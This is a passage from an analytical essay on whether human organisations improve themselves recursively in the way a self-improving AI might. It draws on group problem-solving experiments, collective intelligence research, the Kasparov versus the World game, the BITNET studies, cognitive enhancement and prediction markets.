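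The mathematics of feedback supports this last point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, examines the generation time, which is how long a system takes to complete one loop of improvement. Growth cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. In an organisation, one loop might involve noticing a problem, agreeing on a remedy, retraining the staff and finding out whether it worked. Good management could cut this from two years to six months, but could not bring it close to zero, because people need weeks to learn a new routine. The organisation could still grow at an increasing rate for some time, because the paper also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity. Bostrom's explanation would look wrong if organisations that greatly shortened their loops did not improve any faster,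 since something other than human pace would then be holding them back.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, doubts that organisation can make up for a lack of ability in a group's members. In "Things That Are Not Superintelligences", he observes that no number of ordinary eight-year-olds, however well organised, would beat a chess grandmaster. AISafety.info gives a scientific example, saying that Einstein invented general relativity but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. Nobody has tested this. A group that regularly solved problems too hard for any of its members to understand would refute Alexander's claim. But the claim explains the lack of an explosion only if designing a better organisation requires ideas like Einstein's. It may instead require many modest ideas, as Hanson says better tools do.

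Alexander also warns against drawing too much from the comparison. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he replies to an article by Chiang that likened superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism. Alexander accepts that corporations and AI systems may both chase a goal while ignoring everything else people value, but he denies that this makes fear of AI absurd. He notes that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody infers from this that they will never exist. (Some readers objected that Chiang was criticising capitalism rather than really making an argument about AI.) Alexander's warning applies to the present question too, because two systems can be equally single-minded and still improve themselves at very different rates.

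### Where the two views part

Both sides can often claim the same evidence. In the 2012 discussion, one commenter cited work by West and Bettencourt on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies. Profit per employee fell as the companies grew, and the average modern corporation lasted only 40 to 50 years. The commenter took this to show that organisations are very unlike AI. Another asked whether every system with many parts, including computers, has the same problem, since doubling the number of processors in a cluster does not halve the time a calculation takes. A third replied that many computing tasks can be divided so cleanly that a well-designed system loses little efficiency as it grows.

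The same research found that cities become more productive per head as they grow, though their inhabitants have the same brains as people in companies and speak no faster. This is the biggest problem for the human-limits view, because it means human limits alone cannot explain why companies do worse with size. The figures don't settle the larger dispute, because they cover only the effects of size, and a company could do worse as it grows but still get better at improving itself.

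A sharper disagreement is over how much of research consists of thinking. Chollet wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling, and asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If nothing but thinking speeds up, a 50-fold gain implies that everything else takes up only about 2 per cent of the time now. If everything else took up half the time, the gain would be less than twofold. This calculation is too strict, because faster thinkers could choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, as Yudkowsky expected. But the share of time spent thinking could be measured in each field, and it matters for organisations as much as for AI. Abler members could make a laboratory many times more productive if thinking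 takes up nearly all of its time, but not if it takes up half.

The two sides also disagree about what we can learn from the range of human ability. Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he expected little from an even better brain. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains share one design. An ability that needed ten separate inherited parts, each found in half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for evolution to build on it. Exceptional people therefore have a slightly better version of the same brain, with nothing fundamentally new. If this is right, the careers of geniuses are little evidence of what a different kind of mind could do, though they are some evidence of what organisations could do, since organisations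 can only hire from the human range.

Yudkowsky blames the slow progress of science on the way people organise it, while Thorstad thinks that good ideas are getting harder to find. If bureaucracy is the main problem, a field that removed it should speed up and stay faster, but if ideas are getting harder to find, the field should slow down again once its researchers have used up the discoveries that bad organisation had kept from them.

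Both kinds of limit may well be real, in which case people would hit the lower one first. In one exchange in the 2012 discussion, the participants came to agree that organisations improve themselves recursively, and one of them said the remaining question was whether organisations have a far lower ceiling than AI. The human-limits view implies that they do, while the general-limits view implies that the two ceilings are close together, or at least that a system would slow down long before it reached the higher one. Part of this can be tested without AI, by giving an organisation more able members or faster communication and seeing how soon something else limits its improvement.

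## How far groups outthink their members

The parity argument rests on the premise that organisations already think better than individuals. Whether they do depends on the comparison. A group can beat its average member just by letting its best member answer. Beating the best member is harder, and beating the best answer from the same number of people working separately is harder still. This last comparison measures what people gain from being organised.

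### Where the gains come from

The simplest gain comes from division of labour. Ten accountants can prepare roughly ten times as many tax returns as one, although the returns will be no better. Specialisation adds skills that no single person has time to learn. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there. A surgeon who does nothing else also gets better at surgery, but surgery at the hospital is still only as good as its surgeons.

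Groups can also average their members' judgements. Suppose four people guess the weight of a 200-gram object at 170, 190, 212 and 240 grams. They are wrong by 23 grams on average, but the mean of their guesses is 203 grams, because the high and low errors nearly cancel. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, which AI Impacts summarises, averaged estimates of weight beat individual ones, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Each additional person helps less, though. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone guesses 20 grams too low because the object looks lighter than it is, the average will also be 20 grams too low, however many people guess.

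A larger group can do worse when it decides by majority vote. *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes research showing that moderately sized groups can be more accurate than individuals or large crowds when they face a mixture of easy questions and misleading ones, which most people get wrong. Suppose four questions in five are easy, and each person has a 90 per cent chance of getting an easy question right and a 40 per cent chance of getting a misleading one right. Someone who answers alone gets 80 per cent right overall, and a majority vote among five people gets about 86 per cent. A vote among a million people gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so its score is back to 80 per cent.

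A group can collect many ideas and keep the best. If the quality of people's ideas averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, the best of 10 ideas averages about 123 points, the best of 100 about 138 and the best of 1,000 about 149. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if people think independently and the group recognises the best idea.

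### Parallel and serial tasks

Most of these gains require people to work at the same time. Checking a 1,000-page encyclopedia for mistakes is a parallel task, because 100 people can take ten pages each. A long calculation in which every step uses the previous result is serial, so 100 people could do 100 such calculations in the time one person takes to do one, but they could not finish any of them sooner. AISafety.info similarly says that no number of people will program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move.

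A continuous train of thought is especially hard to share. Someone planning a military campaign may have a dozen half-formed considerations in mind, and has to put them into words before anyone else can continue the planning. The group can either do this work at every handover or leave the thinking to one person.

Most real tasks combine work that can be split between people with work that can't. Suppose a job would take one person 100 hours, 10 of which are a single train of thought. Fifty people could finish it in just under 12 hours. If the train of thought takes 60 of the 100 hours, they need nearly 61, so adding 49 people saves less than 40 per cent of the time. These figures ignore time spent coordinating.

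### Experiments with small groups

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53 per cent) and the individuals in 5 of 63 (8 per cent).

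Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how much of this gap required any cooperation. If a share p of people can solve a puzzle alone, the chance that a random group of four includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^4

On a similar puzzle about jealous husbands, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded, so the formula predicts success for 46 per cent of groups. Three of the five groups succeeded, and a difference that small could be chance. The formula failed on the missionaries puzzle, which no individual solved but three groups did. Lorge and Solomon then supposed that each puzzle had two stages, which different members could solve. Using plausible guesses about how many people could manage each stage, they predicted that 61 per cent of groups would solve the husbands puzzle. They chose the guesses to fit the results, so this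 shows only that pooling abilities could explain them.

Shaw thought groups did well partly because members caught one another's mistakes. On the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did. Nobody solved two of her harder problems, but according to AI Impacts, most of the suggestions that groups rejected on those two were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. This is direct evidence that members corrected one another's errors.

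Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead later found a similar imbalance in *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), which compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a hidden rule. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second best at recognising the correct one. If this carries over to organisations, they should be better at rejecting bad reforms than at recognising the best one.

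Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked 760 students to work out, in as few trials as possible, which number each letter in a code stood for. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, while pairs did no better than two people working apart. Groups of three did as well as groups of five. Jarrett (2006) adds in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* that individuals may still beat groups at brainstorming.

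In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that adding members stopped helping at an even smaller group size. On problems modelled on Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. The game is largely serial because a good question depends on the previous answer, so extra players can only help choose the next question. A more suggestive exception comes from Thorndike's 1938 experiments, in which groups were better than individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Members solving a crossword can each fill in any clue they know, but when making one they have to fit each word to those already in place.

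Groups of students who have just met may be a poor guide to organisations. AI Impacts also describes a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups with a history of working together detected deception better than new groups did. Earlier research had found no difference between new groups and individuals. Firms may therefore get more out of their members than experiments on students who have just met suggest, though the experiments on group size give little reason to think the gain keeps growing as firms hire more people.

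### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. Across two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. One factor, called c, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. It also predicted the groups' performance at draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52) and on an architectural design task (0.28).

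Surprisingly, c correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15). Groups did better when members shared the talking more equally and were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes. If this is right, an organisation could become considerably more capable without recruiting more intelligent people, which would weaken the human-limits view. But c measures differences between groups, so a high score does not mean that a group outthinks its best member.

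Crede and Howardson re-examined six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017) and found that the factor explained little of the performance on many tasks. They suspected that some of the remaining pattern was an artefact. Groups that make no effort do badly on every task, so a few such groups can make scores on different tasks correlate even if no general ability underlies them. Clustered observations can have a similar effect. Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Woolley's. They found that smart people make smart groups, as the blog post *Want a smart team?* (2017) reports. Members' individual IQ scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

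Woolley's team replied to Crede and Howardson in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). It followed with much more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor again explained about 44 per cent of the variation, and the way members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did. With so many groups, this result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the same team and used its own online tests, and that only about half had been published.

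*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Across the studies that could be combined, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, against 0.06 for members' average IQ. c's apparent advantage is uncertain because the IQ figure comes from only five samples, and three older meta-analyses had put it at about 0.28.

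Recent work complicates the idea of a single factor. In their 2024 study of 29 groups, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted better than one, roughly corresponding to acquired knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, re-examined the 22 studies and now favour a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), a study of pairs, gives equal weight to cognitive ability and confidence, plus a "pinch" of social sensitivity. Members' ability probably matters much more than the 2010 study suggested. There is also some doubt about which tasks c covers. Rowe and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles.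 Planning and creative work did not fit it, and redesigning an organisation seems closer to those.

### Kasparov versus the World

These groups had at most six members. A far larger one formed in June 1999, when Microsoft invited internet users to play a game of chess together against Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player. Kasparov played White, and the two sides alternated, with one move a day. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 advised the World team. Each recommended a move independently (Marko and Haworth, 1999, *The Kasparov-World Match*). Under Microsoft's rules, people could vote for one of those moves or for their own, and the team played whichever got the most votes (Microsoft, 1999, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*).

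Voting is a bad way to carry out a long plan, because each day's winning majority may want a different plan. The team's online forum was little help at first. Its members put more energy into insulting one another than into analysis, according to Wikipedia's *Kasparov versus The World*. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, read the forum anyway. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen describes how she drew out its best ideas and built a network of strong players to correspond with. On move 10 the team's queen attacked two of Kasparov's central pawns at once, and he could not save both. The move opened up the game and raised Krush's standing, and forum members cooperated more from then on. Richard Bean, who described the match on the technology site Slashdot, thought that she put in far more effort than the other three coaches. He also noted that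 for part of the game, voting required only a valid email address.

The game was close. Kasparov offered a pawn at move 32, which led to an ending that Krush calls unclear in *Kasparov Versus the World - An Analysis*. The chess.com member Eti_Okwe_Eri_Okwe writes in *one vs many* (2008) that the game lasted 124 days and ended on move 62, when 51.01 per cent voted to resign.

Establishing where the World had lost was harder than Ken Regan, an international master who worked with Krush, had expected. He had thought it would take a couple of weeks. His website *Kasparov Versus the World* lists an analysis called "Black's draw with 51...Ka1", which implies that the World could still have drawn on move 51 by moving its king into the corner. Regan also thought he had refuted Kasparov's analysis of another queen move at move 58. His teammate Peter Karrer then used a computer to analyse the ending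 exhaustively. This confirmed the refutation but also revealed two wins for White that everyone had missed, as Regan reports in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*.

A crowd of mostly much weaker players came within a move or so of drawing with Kasparov, the best player in the world, but still lost. The crowd was good at the parallel part of chess, exploring many possible continuations at once, but depended heavily on Krush to turn the results into a plan. This was only one game, and chess programs complicate the comparison. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* says that programs could already be helpful in 1999, and that Kasparov announced a forced mate after consulting one.

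No one person, however brilliant, could design an airliner to compete with Boeing's. The work requires expertise in engines, wings, electronics and much else, and would take one person far longer than a career. Once the engineers have agreed how much each part may weigh and how it connects to the rest, hundreds of teams can work at the same time and test their parts separately. A chess position can't be divided this way, because whether a pawn move on one side of the board is good can depend on where the king stands on the other.

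### Is self-improvement parallel or serial?

Organisations have much greater breadth than individuals and get far more done. They can do more than many small jobs at once, since they can design a single object, such as an airliner, that nobody could have designed alone. But they are no faster than people at following a single train of thought, and there is little evidence that their ideas are of a different quality. In a small exception, groups solved the missionaries puzzle when no individual did, though any of the students could have understood the answer. In Bostrom's terms, organisations resemble a modest version of collective superintelligence but don't meet the criteria for speed or quality superintelligence.

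Some of the work of improving an organisation can be done in parallel. A retailer with 50 branches can try 50 reforms in the same year, which no single shopkeeper could do. How much the retailer gains depends on whether the reforms can be combined. If they concern separate matters, such as hiring, stock records and staff rotas, it can adopt every one that works, and a retailer with 500 branches could find ten times as many.

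If the reforms are rival ways of doing the same thing, the retailer can keep only the best. If reforms do nothing on average and their effects follow a bell curve, the best of 500 will be only about a third better than the best of 50. Many reforms lie in between, because they interfere with one another. For example, a bonus for individual sales may ruin a scheme for sharing customers. Somebody has to think through how the whole would work, and that task is more like chess than aircraft design.

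An organisation has to adopt each new design before it can use it to produce the next, so improvements come one after another however many people take part. Extra people can widen the search at each stage and perhaps make each improvement larger. An organisation may therefore be much better than any individual at finding its next improvement and still take years to go through several rounds.

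## How much better sharing, abler members and better filtering can yield

If an organisation has to adopt its improvements one after another, both the size of each improvement and the wait between them matter. The 2014 discussion proposed three kinds of improvement: faster sharing of information, abler members and better filtering of bad ideas. Researchers have measured aspects of all three, though rarely as a single figure for research output. The measured gains are modest, and those that arrive soonest tend to have the lowest limits.

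### Sharing information

Researchers waste effort when they don't know what their colleagues know or can't find someone with the skill they need. In the 1980s, a computer network called BITNET gave American universities email and file transfer. Universities joined at different times, so economists can estimate how much better connections help by comparing those that had joined with those that had not.

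In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used seven electrical engineering journals to track collaboration among 270 universities from 1981 to 1991. Researchers at two universities were about 40 per cent more likely to write a paper together in a given year once both universities had joined the computer network BITNET, after adjusting for changes in each department's spending and number of young researchers. The likelihood did not rise when only one had joined, or in the years before both had, which suggests that the network itself helped. The increase began the year after adoption, grew for another two years and then levelled off.

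Collaboration between any two universities was already rare, so an increase of 40 per cent meant about one extra collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 connected pairs. The largest increase, 133 per cent, was between top universities and middle-ranking ones. A likely reason is that they could divide the work, with the top university running the expensive equipment and sending the data to its partner for analysis. But the study cannot show whether engineering research became more productive overall, because the number of papers in those journals did not grow.

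Patents are a better guide to total output, since no editor limits their number. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that after a university joined BITNET, its patents per head of the local population rose by about 34 per cent of the average. That figure is inflated because many universities hardly patented at all, and a statistical model better suited to such data gives a rise of 11 per cent. The average patent then received about 13 per cent fewer citations, so the extra patents were probably somewhat less valuable than the others. Newly formed teams produced most of the extra patents.

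The two studies differ on how distance affected the gains. Agrawal and Goldfarb found that top and middle-ranking universities gained most when they were close together, perhaps because email works best between people who also meet. Wernsdorf and colleagues found that nearly all the extra patents came from universities outside densely populated areas. If the second result is the better guide, much of BITNET's benefit came from relieving isolation, which an organisation can do only once. BITNET also seems to have done little for firms, with no significant effect on company inventors, most of whom had no access to it, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain similar to that at universities. An earlier study by Forman and van Zeebroeck, cited by Wernsdorf and colleagues, found that basic internet access did not make inventors in firms more productive.

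These gains look small compared with the growth in possible connections. A group of n members has n(n−1)/2 possible links between pairs. BITNET linked three universities in 1981 and 365 American ones by 1990, so the number of possible links rose from 3 to 66,430. Patents at the universities that joined rose by a third at most.

Links also take time to maintain. Suppose every pair of people in a laboratory needs six minutes a week to keep each other informed. In a laboratory of 100, each person spends about 10 hours of a 40-hour week on this. With 200 people it takes about 20 hours, and with 400 it takes the whole week. The total time left for research is greatest at about 200 people. Beyond that, each recruit takes more research time from colleagues than he or she adds.

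A tool that halves the time each link takes would give everyone in the laboratory of 200 another 10 hours for research, raising research time by half. A second halving would free only 5 more hours, and instant communication another 5, so such tools can at most double the laboratory's research time. If the laboratory instead used each halving to double its staff, output would double only because the number of researchers had doubled.

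Real organisations avoid most of these links by dividing people into teams. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to one another, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. But news then has to pass through two leaders to get from one team to another, and either may fail to see why it matters.

Networks don't make people read faster, either. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that readers' limited attention holds back progress as fields grow. Overloaded readers fall back on papers they already know, and new ideas arrive so quickly that none can gather a following. They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, its ranking of the 50 most cited papers changes a good deal from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation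 is 0.74, so the ranking changes much less.

New papers are also less likely to displace old ones in larger fields. Chu and Evans count a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers falls from 49 per cent in a field of 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in a field of 100,000. The number of disruptive papers still rises, but with steeply diminishing returns. It goes from 490 to 13,000, so a hundredfold increase in papers brings about 27 times as many disruptive ones. For papers in the top 5 per cent for disruption, the share falls from 8.8 to 0.6 per cent, and the same increase brings only about seven times as many.

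The same figures give a rough idea of what better sharing could recover. If the largest fields produced disruptive papers at the same rate as the small ones, they would produce about four times as many as they do now, or about 15 times as many on the stricter test. That large gain supports Goetz's complaint that science cannot absorb its own discoveries, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold loss he estimated. Even this estimate may be too high. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes, and nobody has yet shown how to give each paper in a field of 100,000 the attention it would get in a field of 1,000.

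Better sharing can help people improve sharing further, because those who design networks also use them. Wernsdorf and colleagues found that a network's effect on patents was still growing four years after a university joined, possibly because other universities kept joining and made the network more useful. Once everyone is connected, that source of growth disappears, and the limit is how much people can read and understand.

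### Abler members

Drugs would be the quickest way to make members abler, because they act within hours. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three stimulants that students and office workers take in the hope of thinking better: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Forty healthy adults took each drug and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In each session, participants worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit. As in planning a budget, a good choice depends on how the items combine.

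The drugs made people put in more effort without improving their results. Participants spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the knapsack, especially on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems with methylphenidate as on the hardest with placebo. Yet participants on the drugs were no more likely to find the best solution, and their final knapsacks were worth slightly less on average. Each move improved the knapsack by less, apparently because people searched more randomly.

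People who made better-than-average moves on placebo tended to make worse-than-average ones on the drugs. This is discouraging for an organisation that already hires strong problem-solvers. The trial tested only single doses on one kind of task, so it does not show that stimulants never help. The wider evidence is mixed. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's own thinking). Better memory would be useful in a laboratory, but no known drug makes people much better at research.

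Schooling has a much better record. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The effect lasted throughout life. One of the clearest cases is Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Areas made the change at different times, more or less at random, and the army tested nearly all young men at 19. Researchers used the results for more than 100,000 men to estimate a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015).

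The gain from an extra year of education is smallest in higher education, the stage that research staff have reached. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, report the meta-analysis's figures by stage: 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for an extra year of higher education. They think even the last figure is too high. Clever teenagers are more likely to go to university, and studies try to correct for this with childhood test scores. But those scores measure ability imperfectly, so some of the advantage that students already had looks like an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this and for a crude adult test in one British data set, the gain fell to 0.4 points a year, and it seemed somewhat larger in the first two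 years than later.

An organisation could still send its researchers back to university. A year of study takes 2.5 per cent of a forty-year career. If it adds 0.4 IQ points, each point would have to raise a researcher's output by about 6 per cent to make up for the lost time. If it adds 1.2 points, each would have to raise output by about 2 per cent. This calculation counts only general ability, but people study mainly to learn particular things, and that knowledge may well be worth a year. Extending early schooling would raise ability more, but a child who starts school a year earlier will not join the research staff for another twenty years or so.

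Embryo selection aims at larger gains and takes even longer. In IVF treatment, doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one at a time. Geneticists can add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence, and parents could choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = lead of the best of n embryos × spread of predicted IQ among the embryos

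where the lead is in standard deviations. The best of 2 embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 and the best of 100 is 2.51.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Under that assumption, choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ gives a gain of 4.2 points with 2 embryos, 11.5 with 10 and 18.8 with 100. Predicted IQ would vary that much only with a much better genetic score than anyone had in 2014.

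Five years later, the scores were still not nearly that good. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores and numbers of embryos then available. It also warned that the outcome for any one family was very uncertain. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the large families studied.

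Companies have since promised more. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points. Such figures are predictions from polygenic scores, since no child selected as an embryo in this way has yet grown up. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that, among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, two years of schooling made more difference to intelligence than differences in polygenic scores did.

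Suppose, generously, that choosing among 10 embryos raises IQ by 11.5 points, as Shulman and Bostrom estimate, and that an organisation could recruit only people selected in this way. A child whose embryo was chosen in 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate at 27, in 2054. If research careers last forty years and the organisation replaces its staff at a steady rate, by 2074 half its staff would be people selected as embryos, and the average IQ would have risen by just under 6 points. The full gain would arrive in 2094. With Karavani's estimate, the average would rise by little more than 1 point by 2074.

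Selection could in principle go much further. Shulman and Bostrom also considered deriving eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combining them to make new embryos and selecting again, which would fit several generations of selection into a few years. They thought that five rounds of choosing the best of 10 might add up to 65 IQ points, though probably less because of diminishing returns. The method depends on making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody could do when they wrote. Even half that gain would produce researchers abler than almost anyone alive, and they might well improve the technique. But they would have to grow up first, so each round of improvement that depends on abler researchers would take nearly thirty years.

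Hiring avoids the wait, since the people already exist, but across organisations as a whole it mostly moves talent around. If a laboratory replaces its weakest ten researchers with ten better ones from its rivals, the rivals lose what it gains. There is a net gain only if the recruits do better work there than they did before, for example because the equipment is better or their previous employer underused them. The supply of candidates also shrinks quickly as the standard rises. On the usual IQ scale, the top person in 1,000 scores at least 146 and the top person in 10,000 at least 156, so a laboratory that raises its minimum from 146 to 156 has a tenth as many people to recruit from. Better hiring can therefore help one organisation outpace others, but it contributes little to a general acceleration.

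### Filtering ideas

A filter is useful because most organisations have more ideas than they can try. The group in the earlier example collects 100 ideas whose quality averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 15. The best idea averages about 138, but the group has to recognise it. If its reviewer's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the highest-rated idea averages only about 119, because the expected gain over an average idea is proportional to the correlation.

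More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of four reviewers with independent errors raises the correlation to about 0.76 and the quality of the chosen idea to about 128. Sixteen reviewers raise them to 0.92 and about 135. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the quality above 138, because that is the quality of the group's best idea.

Missing information can lower the limit further. If half the variation in quality depends on facts that nobody will know until someone runs the experiment, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71, however good the reviewers are, and the chosen idea averages at most 127.

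*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores that panels of scientists gave research proposals with the later results, using more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held among applicants with similar records and institutions, so the scores reflected more than reputation. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, for the reasons Chu and Evans give, but the patents show the same pattern.

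Individual reviewers look much less reliable. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) recreated the review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. One reason may be that the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so none was bad enough for everyone to reject. Two differences between the studies help to reconcile them. A panel averages out some of its members' errors, and a sample of 130,000 grants is large enough to detect even a weak ability to tell good proposals from better ones. An organisation choosing among a few dozen strong proposals can't expect much help from such a weak ability.

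There is probably room for improvement. The internal prediction markets that Yudkowsky mentioned are one of the few new filters that firms have tried. Staff typically trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies that the event has about a 70 per cent chance. Anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price, including a junior engineer whom nobody would consult in a meeting.

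In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm. The markets forecast better than the firms' own experts, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent. Because this measure squares each error, a 25 per cent reduction corresponds to a typical error about 13 per cent smaller. Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, but the markets' biases generally shrank over time.

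Most firms that tried these markets have dropped them, even though a firm can have such a forecast within days and a gain of this size seems easy to get. The usual explanation, which Yudkowsky's remarks also suggest, is that forecasts embarrass managers. A manager who has promised a product by June gains nothing from a public price of 20 cents. If the product is late, everyone can see there was a warning, and if it is on time, the market has undermined the team for no reason. Employees who know this may also be reluctant to bet against their superiors.

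There are also less cynical explanations. Someone has to write questions that events will settle clearly, and staff have to spend time trading. The forecast is worth this effort only if it might change a decision, and a slightly better estimate of next month's sales often won't.

Markets are also less suited to choosing ideas than to predicting events. A firm choosing between two reforms needs to know what would happen under each. It can let people bet on both and cancel the bets on the reform it doesn't adopt, but then nobody learns whether those bets were right. Markets work best on questions whose answers will soon be known anyway. They are therefore poorly suited to research, where an idea's value may take ten years to emerge, and to reorganisation, where the firm can never observe the alternative.

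A better filter helps an organisation choose its next improvement, but each further improvement to the filter helps less. In the example, going from 1 reviewer to 4 adds 9 points, from 4 to 16 adds 7, and a perfect filter would add only 3 more.

### Combining the three routes

| Route | Measured or predicted gain | Delay | What limits it | Does it help to find the next gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
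| Sharing information | University patents up 11 to 34 per cent after BITNET | One to four years | Time to read and understand; the hours that communication now takes | Yes, until everyone is connected |
| Abler members | 1 to 5 IQ points per extra year of schooling; about 2.5 predicted from embryo selection; no clear gain from stimulants | Hours for drugs; about 20 years for early schooling; nearly 30 for embryo selection | For hiring and schooling, the human range; for selection, the accuracy of the scores | Yes, but only after the new researchers have grown up |
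| Filtering ideas | Up to 25 per cent lower mean squared error in company forecasts | Days for a forecast; years to learn whether an idea was good | The best idea available, and what anyone can yet know about it | Yes, but each improvement to the filter adds less |

The routes can relieve one another's limits. Better filters keep faster sharing from overwhelming readers with ideas, and abler members supply better ideas to filter. These interactions could accelerate improvement, but the effect may be small. In the earlier example of a group with 100 ideas and one reviewer, suppose that sharing doubles the number of ideas, abler members raise the ideas' average quality by 5 points and the number of reviewers rises to sixteen. Separately, these changes add about 2, 5 and 16 points. Together they add 24, barely more than their sum.

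Quality points don't measure research output, and a slightly better idea is sometimes worth a hundred times as much as the next best. So let us assume larger gains than were measured, with sharing and filtering each raising an organisation's output by a third and abler members doubling it. Together, these gains make it about 3.6 times as productive. In the model with r at 0.5 and a first doubling of ten years, the second doubling then takes about five and a half years instead of 20, the third takes 11 and the fourth 22. The organisation is well ahead of where it would have been, but its growth is slowing again. If r were above 1, an explosion would happen even without these gains, and they would only bring it forward.

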